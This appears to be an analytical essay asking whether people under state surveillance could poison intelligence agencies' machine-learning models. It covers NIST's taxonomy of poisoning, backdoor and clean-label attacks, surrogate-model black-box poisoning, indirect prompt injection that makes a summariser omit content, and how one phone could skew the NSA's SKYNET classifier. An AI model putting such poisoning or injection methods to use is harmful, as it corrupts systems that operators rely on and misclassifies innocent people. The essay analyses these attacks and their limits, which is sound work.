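# Whether surveillance targets can know enough to poison intelligence models

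## What poisoning an intelligence model would involve

Intelligence agencies collect more phone calls, messages and images than their staff can review, and they use machine learning to sort them. Some of their models are trained on public data and others on the collected material itself, so people under surveillance can supply training data without meaning to. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has been training a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, on millions of Arabic conversations obtained by surveilling Palestinians.

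Data poisoning means placing data where a model will train on it, to change what the model learns. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and targeted software that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. A surveillance target is a state, group or person whose communications or movements an agency collects. Such a target seems well placed to try poisoning because it can say whatever it likes on the phone, but it has much more difficulty finding out what the agency does with the call.

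### One phone call, from collection to retraining

Suppose a man phones his brother to say he will bring the car on Thursday. Agencies publish little about how such a call might end up in a model, and their practices no doubt differ, but most of the steps follow from how machine learning works.

The agency needs access to the channel that carries the call, such as a phone network, a cable or a messaging service. On an encrypted app, it may get only the metadata, which records who called whom, when, where and on which device. If the agency does not tap the channel, it gets nothing, and nothing from the brothers enters the model.

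The agency then has to decide what to keep. It may keep only calls that match a selector (an identifier such as a phone number or email address), or it may keep nearly everything and search it later, which seems to be closer to what Unit 8200 did. A Guardian story excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) described a system that collected millions of calls by Palestinian civilians each day and stored them in Microsoft's Azure cloud, until Microsoft ended the unit's access to some of its technology.

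An intelligence service may store a call without training a model on it. French lawmakers, for instance, have treated keeping material for training as a separate question. One parliamentary mission's *Liste des propositions de mission d'information* proposed a special retention regime for the data that the intelligence services' AI tools need in their learning phase. A bill on intelligence, in the version annexed to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 02 juin 2021* (2021), required the services to destroy material held for technical research once they no longer needed it to validate a tool, and in any case within five years of collecting it.

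If the agency does want to train a model on the call, it may attach a label, which is the category the model should learn to assign. An analyst could listen and mark the man as "courier" or "not courier". A program could also copy the label from a list of numbers already linked to known people, which takes far less work. SKYNET, an American programme that leaked slides describe as scoring phone users by their resemblance to couriers, needed such labels. A language model can do without them for most of its training, because it learns by predicting the next words of a text. Unit 8200 wanted its model to understand spoken Arabic and trained it on phone conversations and text messages, according to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. A model like that would use the remark about the car on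 Thursday as another example of Arabic.

Engineers then choose a training window, the span of past collection used in one round of training, and train the model. One call among millions changes the result very little. Later, when people have changed their phones and habits, the engineers retrain on newer data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes training from scratch, where the model starts from random values, from fine-tuning, where engineers adjust an existing model. If the agency trains from scratch on a newer window, the brothers' call may be too old to be included, in which case it no longer affects the model. If the agency fine-tunes the old model, some of the call's influence may remain even after the recording is gone.

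The call can drop out at any of these steps, and nobody tells the brothers.

### Poisoning, evasion and deception

A false call can harm an agency in several ways, most of which are not poisoning. NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion mainly by when the attack happens. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training samples, which changes the model that training produces. In evasion, the attacker shapes an input so that an already trained model produces a wrong output, without changing the model itself.

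Three US Army researchers, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, give hypothetical examples of poisoning and evasion in an article for the Modern War Institute. In the poisoning example, an army that expects the Americans to photograph its armoured vehicles paints red stars on them in peacetime. A model trained on the photographs learns that enemy armour carries red stars, and when war comes the army sends out vehicles without them. In the evasion example, the army finds out that an existing model learned from pictures of tanks in desert camouflage, and repaints its tanks for woodland. The poisoning example is a little too simple, since older photographs of unmarked tanks would presumably still be in the training set, but it is one of the clearest illustrations of how a surveillance target could shape the data collected on it.

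Deceiving human analysts is an older practice than poisoning models. Starck and colleagues liken poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German planners before the Normandy landings. They hold that the underlying method is the same, and they are right about how the false material is made, but the effects differ. A deceived analyst has a false belief about one matter and may drop it when better evidence comes in, whereas a poisoned model also makes errors in cases the false material never mentioned, and these can last until it is retrained. Deception can also contribute to poisoning if an analyst believes a staged call and gives it a false label that is then used to train the model.

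Another related attack, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, arose with language models. If an agency uses a model to summarise intercepted messages, a message could contain text that the model treats as an instruction, for example to leave something out of the summary. This can happen even if the model is never trained on the messages. The attack affects the model's output only while the message is in its input, and it doesn't change the model itself. Some writers use "poisoning" more broadly. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes tampering with ready-made models and with the reference collections that a model searches when it answers. The narrower meaning suits the question of surveillance targets better, because the timing of retraining matters only if the attack works through what the model learns.

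Attackers who poison a model usually have one of three goals. An indiscriminate attack makes the model less accurate overall. A targeted attack causes errors on one chosen case or group without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when a hidden trigger, a word or pattern, appears in the input.

The indiscriminate attack looks the least promising for a surveillance target. It often requires poisoning a large share of the training data, and NIST notes that engineers can usually spot it from their ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted and backdoor attacks suit a surveillance target better than they suit most attackers. Backdoors require control over both the training data and the later inputs, and a target that keeps using the same phone may produce both. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks only work if the attacker knows in advance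 exactly which inputs the model should misclassify, and a surveillance target can at least plan its own future calls.

The target writes the examples but someone else labels them, which limits the attack. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning. It gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared threat database but antivirus software labels them. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker also sets the labels.

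### What an attacker may know

NIST also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's design and the settings that engineers chose for training. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to study the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may have query access, which means they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. The attacker might know the model's design but not its learned values, or might have data that resembles the training data but not the training data itself.

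A surveillance target is near the black-box end, but has even less access than a typical black-box attacker. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through interfaces that exist for normal use, and an intelligence model has no such interface for outsiders. The target would have to use the other black-box method that Cinà and colleagues describe, which most black-box poisoning work relies on. The attacker gathers stand-in data, trains a surrogate model on it, designs the attack against the surrogate and hopes it also works on the real model. Building a decent surrogate takes some idea of what the real model is and what it learned from. The target knows every call it made itself, and those calls are part of the training data if the agency kept them. But it does not know everyone else's calls, and a classifier learns what a courier looks like by comparing couriers'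 calls with those.

### Five things a target would need to find out

The steps from collection to retraining turn into a list of questions.

1. Does the agency collect the channel? If not, the target is performing for nobody.
2. Does the agency keep the material for training, and under what label? It may read a call and delete it, or store it for analysts and never train on it.
3. What kind of model learns from it? A model that sees only metadata takes no notice of what the brothers say, and a language model may take no notice of where they were standing.
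4. When does retraining happen? Material planted just after one round has to survive until the next, and must still fall inside the training window when it comes.
5. Did it work? Without feedback, meaning some sign of whether the other side was affected, the target cannot correct a failed attempt or safely rely on a successful one.

A group that guessed all five facts correctly would succeed in poisoning the model without knowing any of them. But a wrong guess can do more harm than wasting the effort. Suppose a group's couriers talk constantly about weddings, hoping the model will come to treat wedding talk as harmless. This might help them if the agency has labeled their phones "not courier". If the agency has already identified the phones as belonging to couriers, the model learns that wedding talk is a sign of couriers, which makes the group easier to find and also makes the model more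 likely to flag families planning weddings. The army with the red stars avoids this problem because a tank is easy to recognize, so its owner can be fairly sure what label the photograph will get.

A surveillance target can write whatever it likes, and it does not need to break in or bribe an engineer, because the agency collects the material itself. Hershkovitz notes more generally that poisoners may only need to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to take it in. But the target cannot inspect the training set or query the model.

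The documented cases of real poisoning come from places where attackers could see more. NIST lists three. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in less than 24 hours in 2016, and could read its replies as they went. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour, and a spammer can test a message on his own inbox. Somebody also submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. In all three cases, the attackers made their material after the model was in public use and relied on it being continuously updated. Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* describes Portal Kombat, a Russia-backed network of websites, as feeding falsehoods to public chatbots. The people who run the network have the same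 advantage, because they can test the chatbots themselves. NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks disinformation, did so and regularly got the network's propaganda back.

### Whether it has happened

A news search on 4 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of a surveillance target poisoning an intelligence agency's model. One search can miss cases, but there are none in the specialist literature either. The real incidents NIST cites involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware service. Hershkovitz, writing specifically about national security, illustrates the threat with Tay, manipulation of Wikipedia and of a public image dataset, the Pravda network (also called Portal Kombat) and a research study on dosing the drug warfarin.

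So far there are only warnings and proposals. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* says that adversaries are actively looking for ways to compromise defence systems, possibly through training data, but it names no military or intelligence model that they have poisoned. Jennifer Swanson, who oversaw software acquisition for the US Army, said "I don't think our data is poisoned now" in Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, though she considered any commercial language model that learns from the internet to be poisoned already. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military models. He expects the best results from a compromised engineer on the other side, even though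 this is the hardest and riskiest route. Such an insider can answer most of the five questions, unlike a party that only feeds the other side's sensors.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders would struggle to tell poisoning from an ordinary mistake. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* recounts how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, drawing on signals intelligence and open sources, led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article does not claim that anyone planted the data, but a reader could not have known if someone had. An agency that found poison in its training set would have good reason to keep quiet, and the target that put it there might never learn that it had worked.

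## What targets can learn about the channels that are collected

A surveillance target that wants to feed false calls to an agency must first know that the agency collects them. Many targets now know in general terms what agencies collect. Anyone who follows the news, for example, knows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gets foreigners' email from American internet companies. But a target rarely knows what is being collected in its own case, for example that the NSA is copying a particular mailbox this month.

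Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a separate court order for each target. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, does not name them. The government must notify a defendant before using certain FISA information in a criminal case, and it did so in six proceedings in 2025. Most Section 702 targets will never stand trial in an American court, so they will not receive this notice.

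In February 2013, the US Supreme Court decided *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke with foreigners whom the government was likely to target. The law that allowed the collection was public, but the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their own communications or was about to, so the court rejected the challenge by five votes to four.

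A man who knows only that agencies collect phone calls can stop discussing his plans on the phone, and if nobody was listening he has lost only some convenience. Poisoning a model requires more specific knowledge. A group that knows only that calls are collected has to spread false calls over many phones and hope that the agency picks up some of them. If the group knows that the agency is tapping a particular phone, it can concentrate its false calls there. It can also better guess how the agency will label the calls, since an agency that singles out a phone by its number has presumably already decided that the owner is of interest. The group still doesn't know whether the agency trains any model on the calls.

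### The Snowden documents

Much of what the public knows about the channels the NSA collects comes from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists, who began publishing them in June 2013. One set of slides described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and stored files from nine American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Skype and Apple. The slides also gave the date when collection from each company began.

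Other leaked documents covered the collection of data from cables. Electrospaces (2017), a blog on signals intelligence, describes this upstream collection as filtering phone and internet traffic by selector at major backbone switches. PRISM also depends on selectors, and both programs operate inside the United States but target foreigners. A foreigner with a Gmail account could therefore learn from the leaks that the NSA was able to get his email, but not whether it had asked for it.

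A leaked court order on bulk phone metadata required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day, with the numbers, times and durations but not the content. Any customer could conclude that the NSA had their records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a customer, sued within days. A federal appeals court accepted that it had standing, and ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme. The ACLU could establish standing where the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had failed because the phone programme collected every customer's records.

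XKEYSCORE is a search system rather than a channel. Slides from 2008 described about 150 sites where it held raw internet traffic for analysts to search, typically keeping content for a few days and metadata for about a month. Such short retention would discourage a poisoner, because the NSA could collect a message and then discard it within a week unless an analyst or an automatic rule picked it out.

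Parsons's *NSA Summaries* catalogues hundreds of published documents by year. They include a user's guide to collecting Skype calls through PRISM, data-flow diagrams for an upstream programme called FAIRVIEW, and country figures from BOUNDLESSINFORMANT, a tool for counting what the NSA collected. Some are specific enough to help a particular state. An internal article from May 2006 describes how a system installed in Kuwait improved the NSA's access to Iranian satellite communications and let it collect both sides of a conversation. Iran could have made good use of this in 2006, but journalists did not publish it until August 2018.

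Both the delay and the filtering are typical. Parsons, who advised journalists on the documents while he was at the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, explains that the journalists removed material that could unduly harm national security or reveal individuals' identities. Selectors are an obvious candidate for removal, so readers of the published files learn about the programmes but seldom learn who was targeted. One exception came in October 2013, when *Der Spiegel* reported that an NSA record listed the mobile number of Angela Merkel, then German chancellor. German prosecutors opened an investigation but dropped it in 2015 because they could not prove from the available evidence that the NSA had tapped the phone. Merkel could therefore learn that her number was listed, but could not establish what the NSA had collected from it.

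### What has changed since 2013

A target relying on the Snowden documents today would get several things wrong. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone metadata in 2015. The replacement left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those connected to a selector. The NSA stopped using that system in 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

Upstream collection used to take in messages that merely mentioned a target's selector, known as "abouts" collection, as well as messages to and from the target. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, the NSA found that it could not stop its staff from breaking the rules on searching this material, so in 2017 it ended "abouts" collection and decided to purge the upstream data it had already gathered. Before then, two people who were not targets could have put a message into the NSA's hands by including a target's email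 address in it, which would have been an unusually easy way to plant material.

Messaging services such as WhatsApp have also changed the channels by adopting end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, points out that a company can't hand over content it can't decrypt. PRISM may therefore yield the content of a person's emails but only the metadata of their encrypted messages.

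The legal position of Section 702 is confusing at present. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the section was subject to automatic repeal on 12 June 2026 but that existing authorisations remain in force until they expire. Lawmakers have stated that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved a one-year authorisation in March. By the Brennan Center's calculation, which the anoni.net article cites, collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial fall in the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section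 702?*

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target once the authorisation runs out, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would probably reduce the collection substantially. The NSA kept collecting foreigners' email after the lapse in June, so a target that read about the lapse and concluded that collection had stopped was mistaken. The same conclusion could be mistaken in March, because the NSA also collects abroad under a presidential order that does not depend on Section 702. The Congressional Research Service also describes a letter in which two senior senators asked the administration to draft a further order if it needs one to fill the gap.

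### Laws, official reports and purchases

Targets can read most of the laws that authorize collection. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it expanded the set of companies that must help to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. A careful reader can infer that renting a server from a small firm offers little protection. ODNI also disclosed that in April 2025 the surveillance court approved a new certification for collecting intelligence on the international drug trade. Trafficking networks now know that the NSA has a legal basis for collecting on people like them, but not which of their members it has selected.

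The decisions that apply these laws are harder to see. According to the Congressional Research Service, the surveillance court's orders are classified and are often released, with redactions, several months later. The March 2026 order had not been released by early December. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes another undisclosed ruling, known only from press reports. In it, the court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

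Targets can learn about some collection channels from oversight bodies. In 2014, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a long account of PRISM and upstream collection, which put much of what Snowden had leaked on the official record. A similar report may not come soon. By April 2026 the board had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

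Britain has put more of its practice into statute. A bulk personal dataset is a collection of personal data, such as a list of travellers or a telephone directory, in which most of the people are not of interest to the intelligence services and are unlikely to become so. The government first acknowledged holding such datasets in 2015, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 required a warrant for them. Amendments in 2024 loosened the rules for datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy". The head of a service can authorise these datasets, individually or by category, generally with a judicial commissioner's approval. The government argued that the older rules were too slow for data that anyone could download, including data the services wanted for training machine-learning tools.

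A poisoner can add material to many public sources without being under surveillance. The act does not require the British services to publish a list of the datasets they hold, so somebody who plants false posts on a public forum knows that a service could lawfully copy them but cannot check whether it did.

Agencies also buy data, and purchases can leave a public record. In 2020 the news site Motherboard found procurement records for Locate X, a product that tracks phones using location data from ordinary apps, and US Special Operations Command confirmed that it had bought access. Few people would have guessed from surveillance law that a weather app might be a channel. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) notes that the US government can legally buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, and that 80 civil rights groups have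 asked for limits on the practice. A contract notice typically lists the product, the buyer and the price, but not which phones are tracked.

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, shows how much these sources reveal when combined. It examines how intelligence agencies use AI, with a focus on Britain. The group had to work from leaked documents, "cryptic procurement requests", policy papers and public statements. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that the government had contracted with Amazon Web Services to host data for the British agencies, and in 2025 the government put another £330 million into its investment fund for national security technology. This evidence is concrete, but the report's conclusions are much less specific. Agencies "appear to be" using AI to make sense of public and private data, and can "likely" analyse sentiment,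 map relationships and predict movement. Privacy International has tracked these agencies for years, yet it could describe only the kinds of data and tools involved, not whose data went into which tool.

### Courts and newspapers

Court cases are among the few public ways people learn about their own surveillance, and they usually learn late. The FBI arrested Jamshid Muhtorov, an Uzbek refugee in Colorado, in January 2012 on terrorism charges. In October 2013 he became the first criminal defendant to receive notice that the government had used Section 702 in his case. A jury convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, in February 2013 of sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He learned of the bulk phone programme's role in his case that summer, when an FBI official defending the programme before Congress cited the case as one of its successes. Both men learned too late to put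 false calls into the collection.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the intelligence services. When it rejects a complaint, it normally tells the person only that it has made no determination in their favour. This can mean either that nobody spied on them or that somebody did so lawfully, so a target of lawful surveillance cannot confirm it this way. The tribunal will confirm surveillance if it was unlawful. In 2015 it found that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had kept an organisation's communications for too long. It first named an Egyptian rights group as the victim, then wrote to say that the communications were Amnesty International's.

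Press investigations are faster, and the most useful one for people under surveillance may be the reporting on Israel's Unit 8200. In August 2025, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the unit stored calls from Gaza and the West Bank in a segregated area of Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that its commander had won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for this area in late 2021. Al Jazeera's *Microsoft cloud used in Israeli mass surveillance of Palestinians* adds that the system had been running since 2022, and that the story came from leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources, some of them in Israeli military intelligence. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025) reported that the army had used the stored material to plan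 airstrikes.

If the system stores most Palestinian calls, a shopkeeper in Hebron can reasonably assume that it has his, even without a published list of targets. He learned this from the reporters while the collection was still going on, along with roughly when it had started. Microsoft's response seven weeks later affected where the unit could store the recordings, but presumably not its collection of calls. Given the unit's language model, the shopkeeper also has some reason to think that calls like his could become training data.

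He has very little influence over the result, though. If a unit stores five million calls a day and one household makes ten false ones, those are only two calls in every million. By contrast, when an agency collects by selector, a smuggler's calls may be a large share of everything it holds on his network, but he doesn't know that it has selected him. The people who can be surest that an agency has their calls therefore tend to be the ones whose calls matter least to it. A large group acting together could get around this, but many more people would have to know about the plan.

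### Spies

Espionage can tell a target which particular line is being tapped now, something public sources almost never reveal. In the 1950s American and British intelligence dug a tunnel into East Berlin to tap Soviet military cables. George Blake, a British intelligence officer working for the KGB, had attended the planning and told Moscow before the digging started. The taps ran for about eleven months from May 1955. The KGB knew throughout which cables were being recorded, and few targets have been better placed to feed a collector false material. It let the operation run, largely to protect Blake.

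Ronald Pelton gave the Soviet Union similar knowledge of another cable. He had left the NSA and was short of money when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1980. He disclosed that the United States was tapping an undersea military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, and the Soviets later found and removed the device. The NSA had chosen that cable partly because the Soviets thought it was too safe to need strong encryption, and they would not have learned otherwise from satellite photographs, laws or newspapers.

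Hackers can now learn remotely about some of the channels that are collected. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American phone companies. Among other things, the hackers had copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Press reports said they may also have obtained lists of phone numbers under surveillance. If so, China could check those lists for the numbers of its own agents in the United States. Such a list would give a target nearly complete knowledge of its own case, although it would cover only domestic wiretaps and not what the NSA collects abroad.

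### How likely a secret is to leak

Targets who have no spies can wait for the next Snowden. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, offered a way to estimate how long they might wait in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), a paper mainly about whether large conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. Suppose $N$ people share a secret, and each has a probability $p$ of exposing it in any one year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is $1-(1-p)^N$. Grimes treated exposures as random events arriving at that rate, so the chance that the secret is out after $t$ years is

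$$L(t) = 1 - e^{-t\,\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

Grimes estimated $p$, the chance that any one person exposes a secret in a given year, from secrets that had come out, including PRISM. For PRISM, he assumed that 30,000 people could have exposed it, roughly the NSA's workforce, and that exposure took about six years. If the chance of exposure within six years was one half, $p$ is about four in a million. He used this value as the one most favourable to the conspirators.

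The formula also helps explain why targets hear about kinds of channel more often than about their own case. At four in a million, a secret that 30,000 people share has about a 68 per cent chance of coming out within ten years. If 30 people know that the agency has selected a particular phone, the chance over the same period is about 0.1 per cent.

Neither figure deserves much trust. Grimes drew his estimates only from secrets that failed, so they may make leaks look more common than they are. There is an error in the other direction too. Most NSA employees probably did not know about PRISM, and if only 3,000 did, the rate per person was ten times higher. One exposure is also very little data. If it came after 180,000 person-years, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 20 in a million. In the first version of the paper some curves had the chance of exposure falling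 over time, which is impossible for a secret that is already out or not, and Grimes published a correction. (The figures here assume a constant number of people and avoid that problem.)

The assumption that people leak independently, one secret each, fits the NSA particularly badly. Snowden exposed hundreds of secrets at once, including many he had never worked on, because he had access to the files. In a case like his, the risk of a leak depends on how many people can open the database, which may be far more than the 30 who deal with one phone. Even then, the phone's owner did not automatically benefit, because the journalists who received the files decided which names to print.

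### What a state, a group and a private person can find out

A state with a capable intelligence service has the best chance of learning which of its own channels are collected. It can recruit someone like Blake, break into the systems that manage wiretaps, and inspect its own cables and exchanges. Technical checks sometimes reveal a list of targets. In 2005 Vodafone's Greek branch found software in its exchanges that had been copying calls from about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Even a state's knowledge is incomplete, because secrecy rules keep most insiders from seeing more than their own part. Blake could report the tunnel but not taps he hadn't heard of, and Pelton was selling what he remembered from a job he had already left.

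An organised group such as a militia or a trafficking network can read everything that journalists and governments publish, and has more reason than most to read it closely. It may also have a sympathiser at a phone company. It learns whether its own phones are monitored largely from arrests, when prosecutors have to produce recordings or when police turn up somewhere that members had mentioned on only one line. This evidence is often ambiguous, since an informer could have told the police the same thing. It is also out of date, because the group has usually lost both the phone and the member who used it.

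People can learn a fair amount about what their provider is able to hand over. According to the anoni.net article, Apple's transparency report lists photos, email and device backups stored in its cloud among the things a FISA order can require. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, answered a subpoena in an ordinary criminal case with only the dates of the account's creation and last connection. When people ask the NSA for their own surveillance file, it replies that it can neither confirm nor deny that one exists. Apple does give some users information about their own case, by warning them when it detects that somebody has probably attacked their phone with commercial spyware. The warning doesn't name the attacker, and an agency that takes the same person's messages from a cable will not trigger it.

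## Which models learn from the material, and how it is labelled

A target that knows an agency collects its calls still has to find out whether any model trains on them, and how they are labelled. Agencies almost never publish this. The fullest public account is of SKYNET, the NSA programme that scored Pakistani phone users by how closely they resembled couriers. It comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden leaked.

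### The search for couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a June 2012 presentation about couriers for al-Qaida's senior leadership. The NSA team had already linked a handful of phones to such couriers and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. It searched about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It used only metadata and chose not to trace the couriers' contacts from phone to phone.

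The team described each phone with 80 features. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, which showed that couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. The positive examples were seven phones that belonged to known couriers. For negative examples, the team drew phones at random and assumed that their owners were innocent. With 55 million phones to draw from, this assumption would nearly always have been correct.

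Its first detector averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. This worked badly, and the team then tried a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the phone moved between cities more than three times in a month. Engineers grow each tree on a different random sample of the training examples and let it use only a few randomly chosen features at each question, so the trees make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that vote "courier".

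The team measured how many ordinary phones each detector wrongly flagged when its threshold was loose enough to catch half of the couriers.

| Detector | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | People in a test of 100,000 | Extrapolated to 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with extra numbers from reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

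The last two columns are calculated, and the final one also assumes that the 100,000 test phones represented all 55 million. The figure of 4,400 is based on only eight people, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 2,000 and 9,000.

To find the extra numbers, the team searched a database of NSA intelligence reports for those that came from one particular office and contained the word "courier". It extracted the mobile numbers and kept the ones with travel patterns it found interesting. This is a quick way to get labels, but it can mislabel a number that belongs, for example, to a courier's cousin. Adding the numbers also did not improve every measure. The average reciprocal rank of the known couriers among the test phones got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

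When the team ran the improved model on all 55 million identifiers, the 500 highest scores included 21 phones that the NSA was already targeting. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The team took this as a sign that it was on the right track, but it shows only that the model's scores matched some of the NSA's earlier choices. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged to Al Jazeera journalist Ahmed Zaidan. His slide includes an entry from TIDE, the US government's database of suspected terrorists, so the government apparently had a record of him already. A reporter who covers militants may well travel in much the same way as their couriers.

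### What one phone could change

With seven couriers as positive examples, each makes up about 14 per cent of the positive training data. In a standard random forest, each example appears in the training samples of about 63 per cent of the trees. If one courier has an odd habit, most of the trees can form a branch for people who share it.

Suppose one of the seven couriers stays at home for the whole training window. The model then has an example of a courier who never travels. Because millions of phones in Pakistan never travel either, it would flag more innocent people, and the other couriers would be harder to pick out. The courier who stayed at home would gain little, since the NSA already has his number. He would also have to know that he is one of the seven and keep using the phone, when most people who learned this would throw it away.

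A courier whom the NSA has not identified has no such influence. His phone had about a one in 550 chance of being among the 100,000 drawn at random from 55 million. For a group with fifty phones, the chance that at least one was drawn is about 9 per cent. If his phone was drawn, the team would have labelled him innocent by assumption, and many trees would have learned to classify phones like his as harmless. That would help him, but he could not arrange it or find out that it had happened.

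A false tip might also have added a phone to the positive examples taken from reports, if it led an analyst to write "courier" next to the number. But the analyst would first have had to believe the tip, and no outsider could have known that an engineer would later search the reports for that word.

### How far to trust the test

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the method on the news site Ars Technica in 2016. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He added that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training.

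The NSA did not test the model on the same couriers it used for training. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains that the agency trained the model on six of the seven couriers and then checked whether it could find the one left out. The slides confirm this. They are less clear about the 100,000 ordinary phones, which may have been used for both training and testing. If so, the reported false alarm rates are too low, because a decision tree trained on a phone labelled innocent will tend to classify that phone as innocent when tested on it.

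Even with a perfect split, there would be only seven couriers, so finding one more or one fewer would change the miss rate by 14 percentage points. All seven also worked for the leadership of one organisation, so the test mainly shows that the organisation's couriers resembled each other. Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative.

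Much of the press coverage went further and suggested that SKYNET was choosing people for drone strikes. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) repeated the figure of nearly 99,000 mislabelled people. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian, questioning whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output for targeting. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports his reply and says such analysis was much more likely to be one source of intelligence among several. Jim Treinen of the security firm ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory, though he shared Ball's worry about the small training set.

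These replies are fairly convincing about drone strikes, but they don't justify the false alarm rates. If Robbins and Treinen are right, poisoning SKYNET would also have achieved less than the headlines imply, because it would have changed the list that analysts started from, but they could still have found a courier by other means.

### What the slides gave away

The second set of slides, published the same day and also titled *SKYNET*, shows that the NSA was acquiring bulk call records from major Pakistani phone companies. Analysts could ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterwards. One slide sketches a courier's route "as described by the targets", so some of the pattern came from the targets' own accounts. The courier models were one item on a longer list of automated searches,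 and people reviewed the results.

That list also included little-used phones that only received calls, phones whose owners kept swapping SIM cards or handsets, and phones that were often off. These are common precautions against surveillance. A courier who changed his SIM every week to avoid being followed gave the NSA a separate reason to look at him. A poisoner who bought several new phones to generate false records would have drawn attention in the same way.

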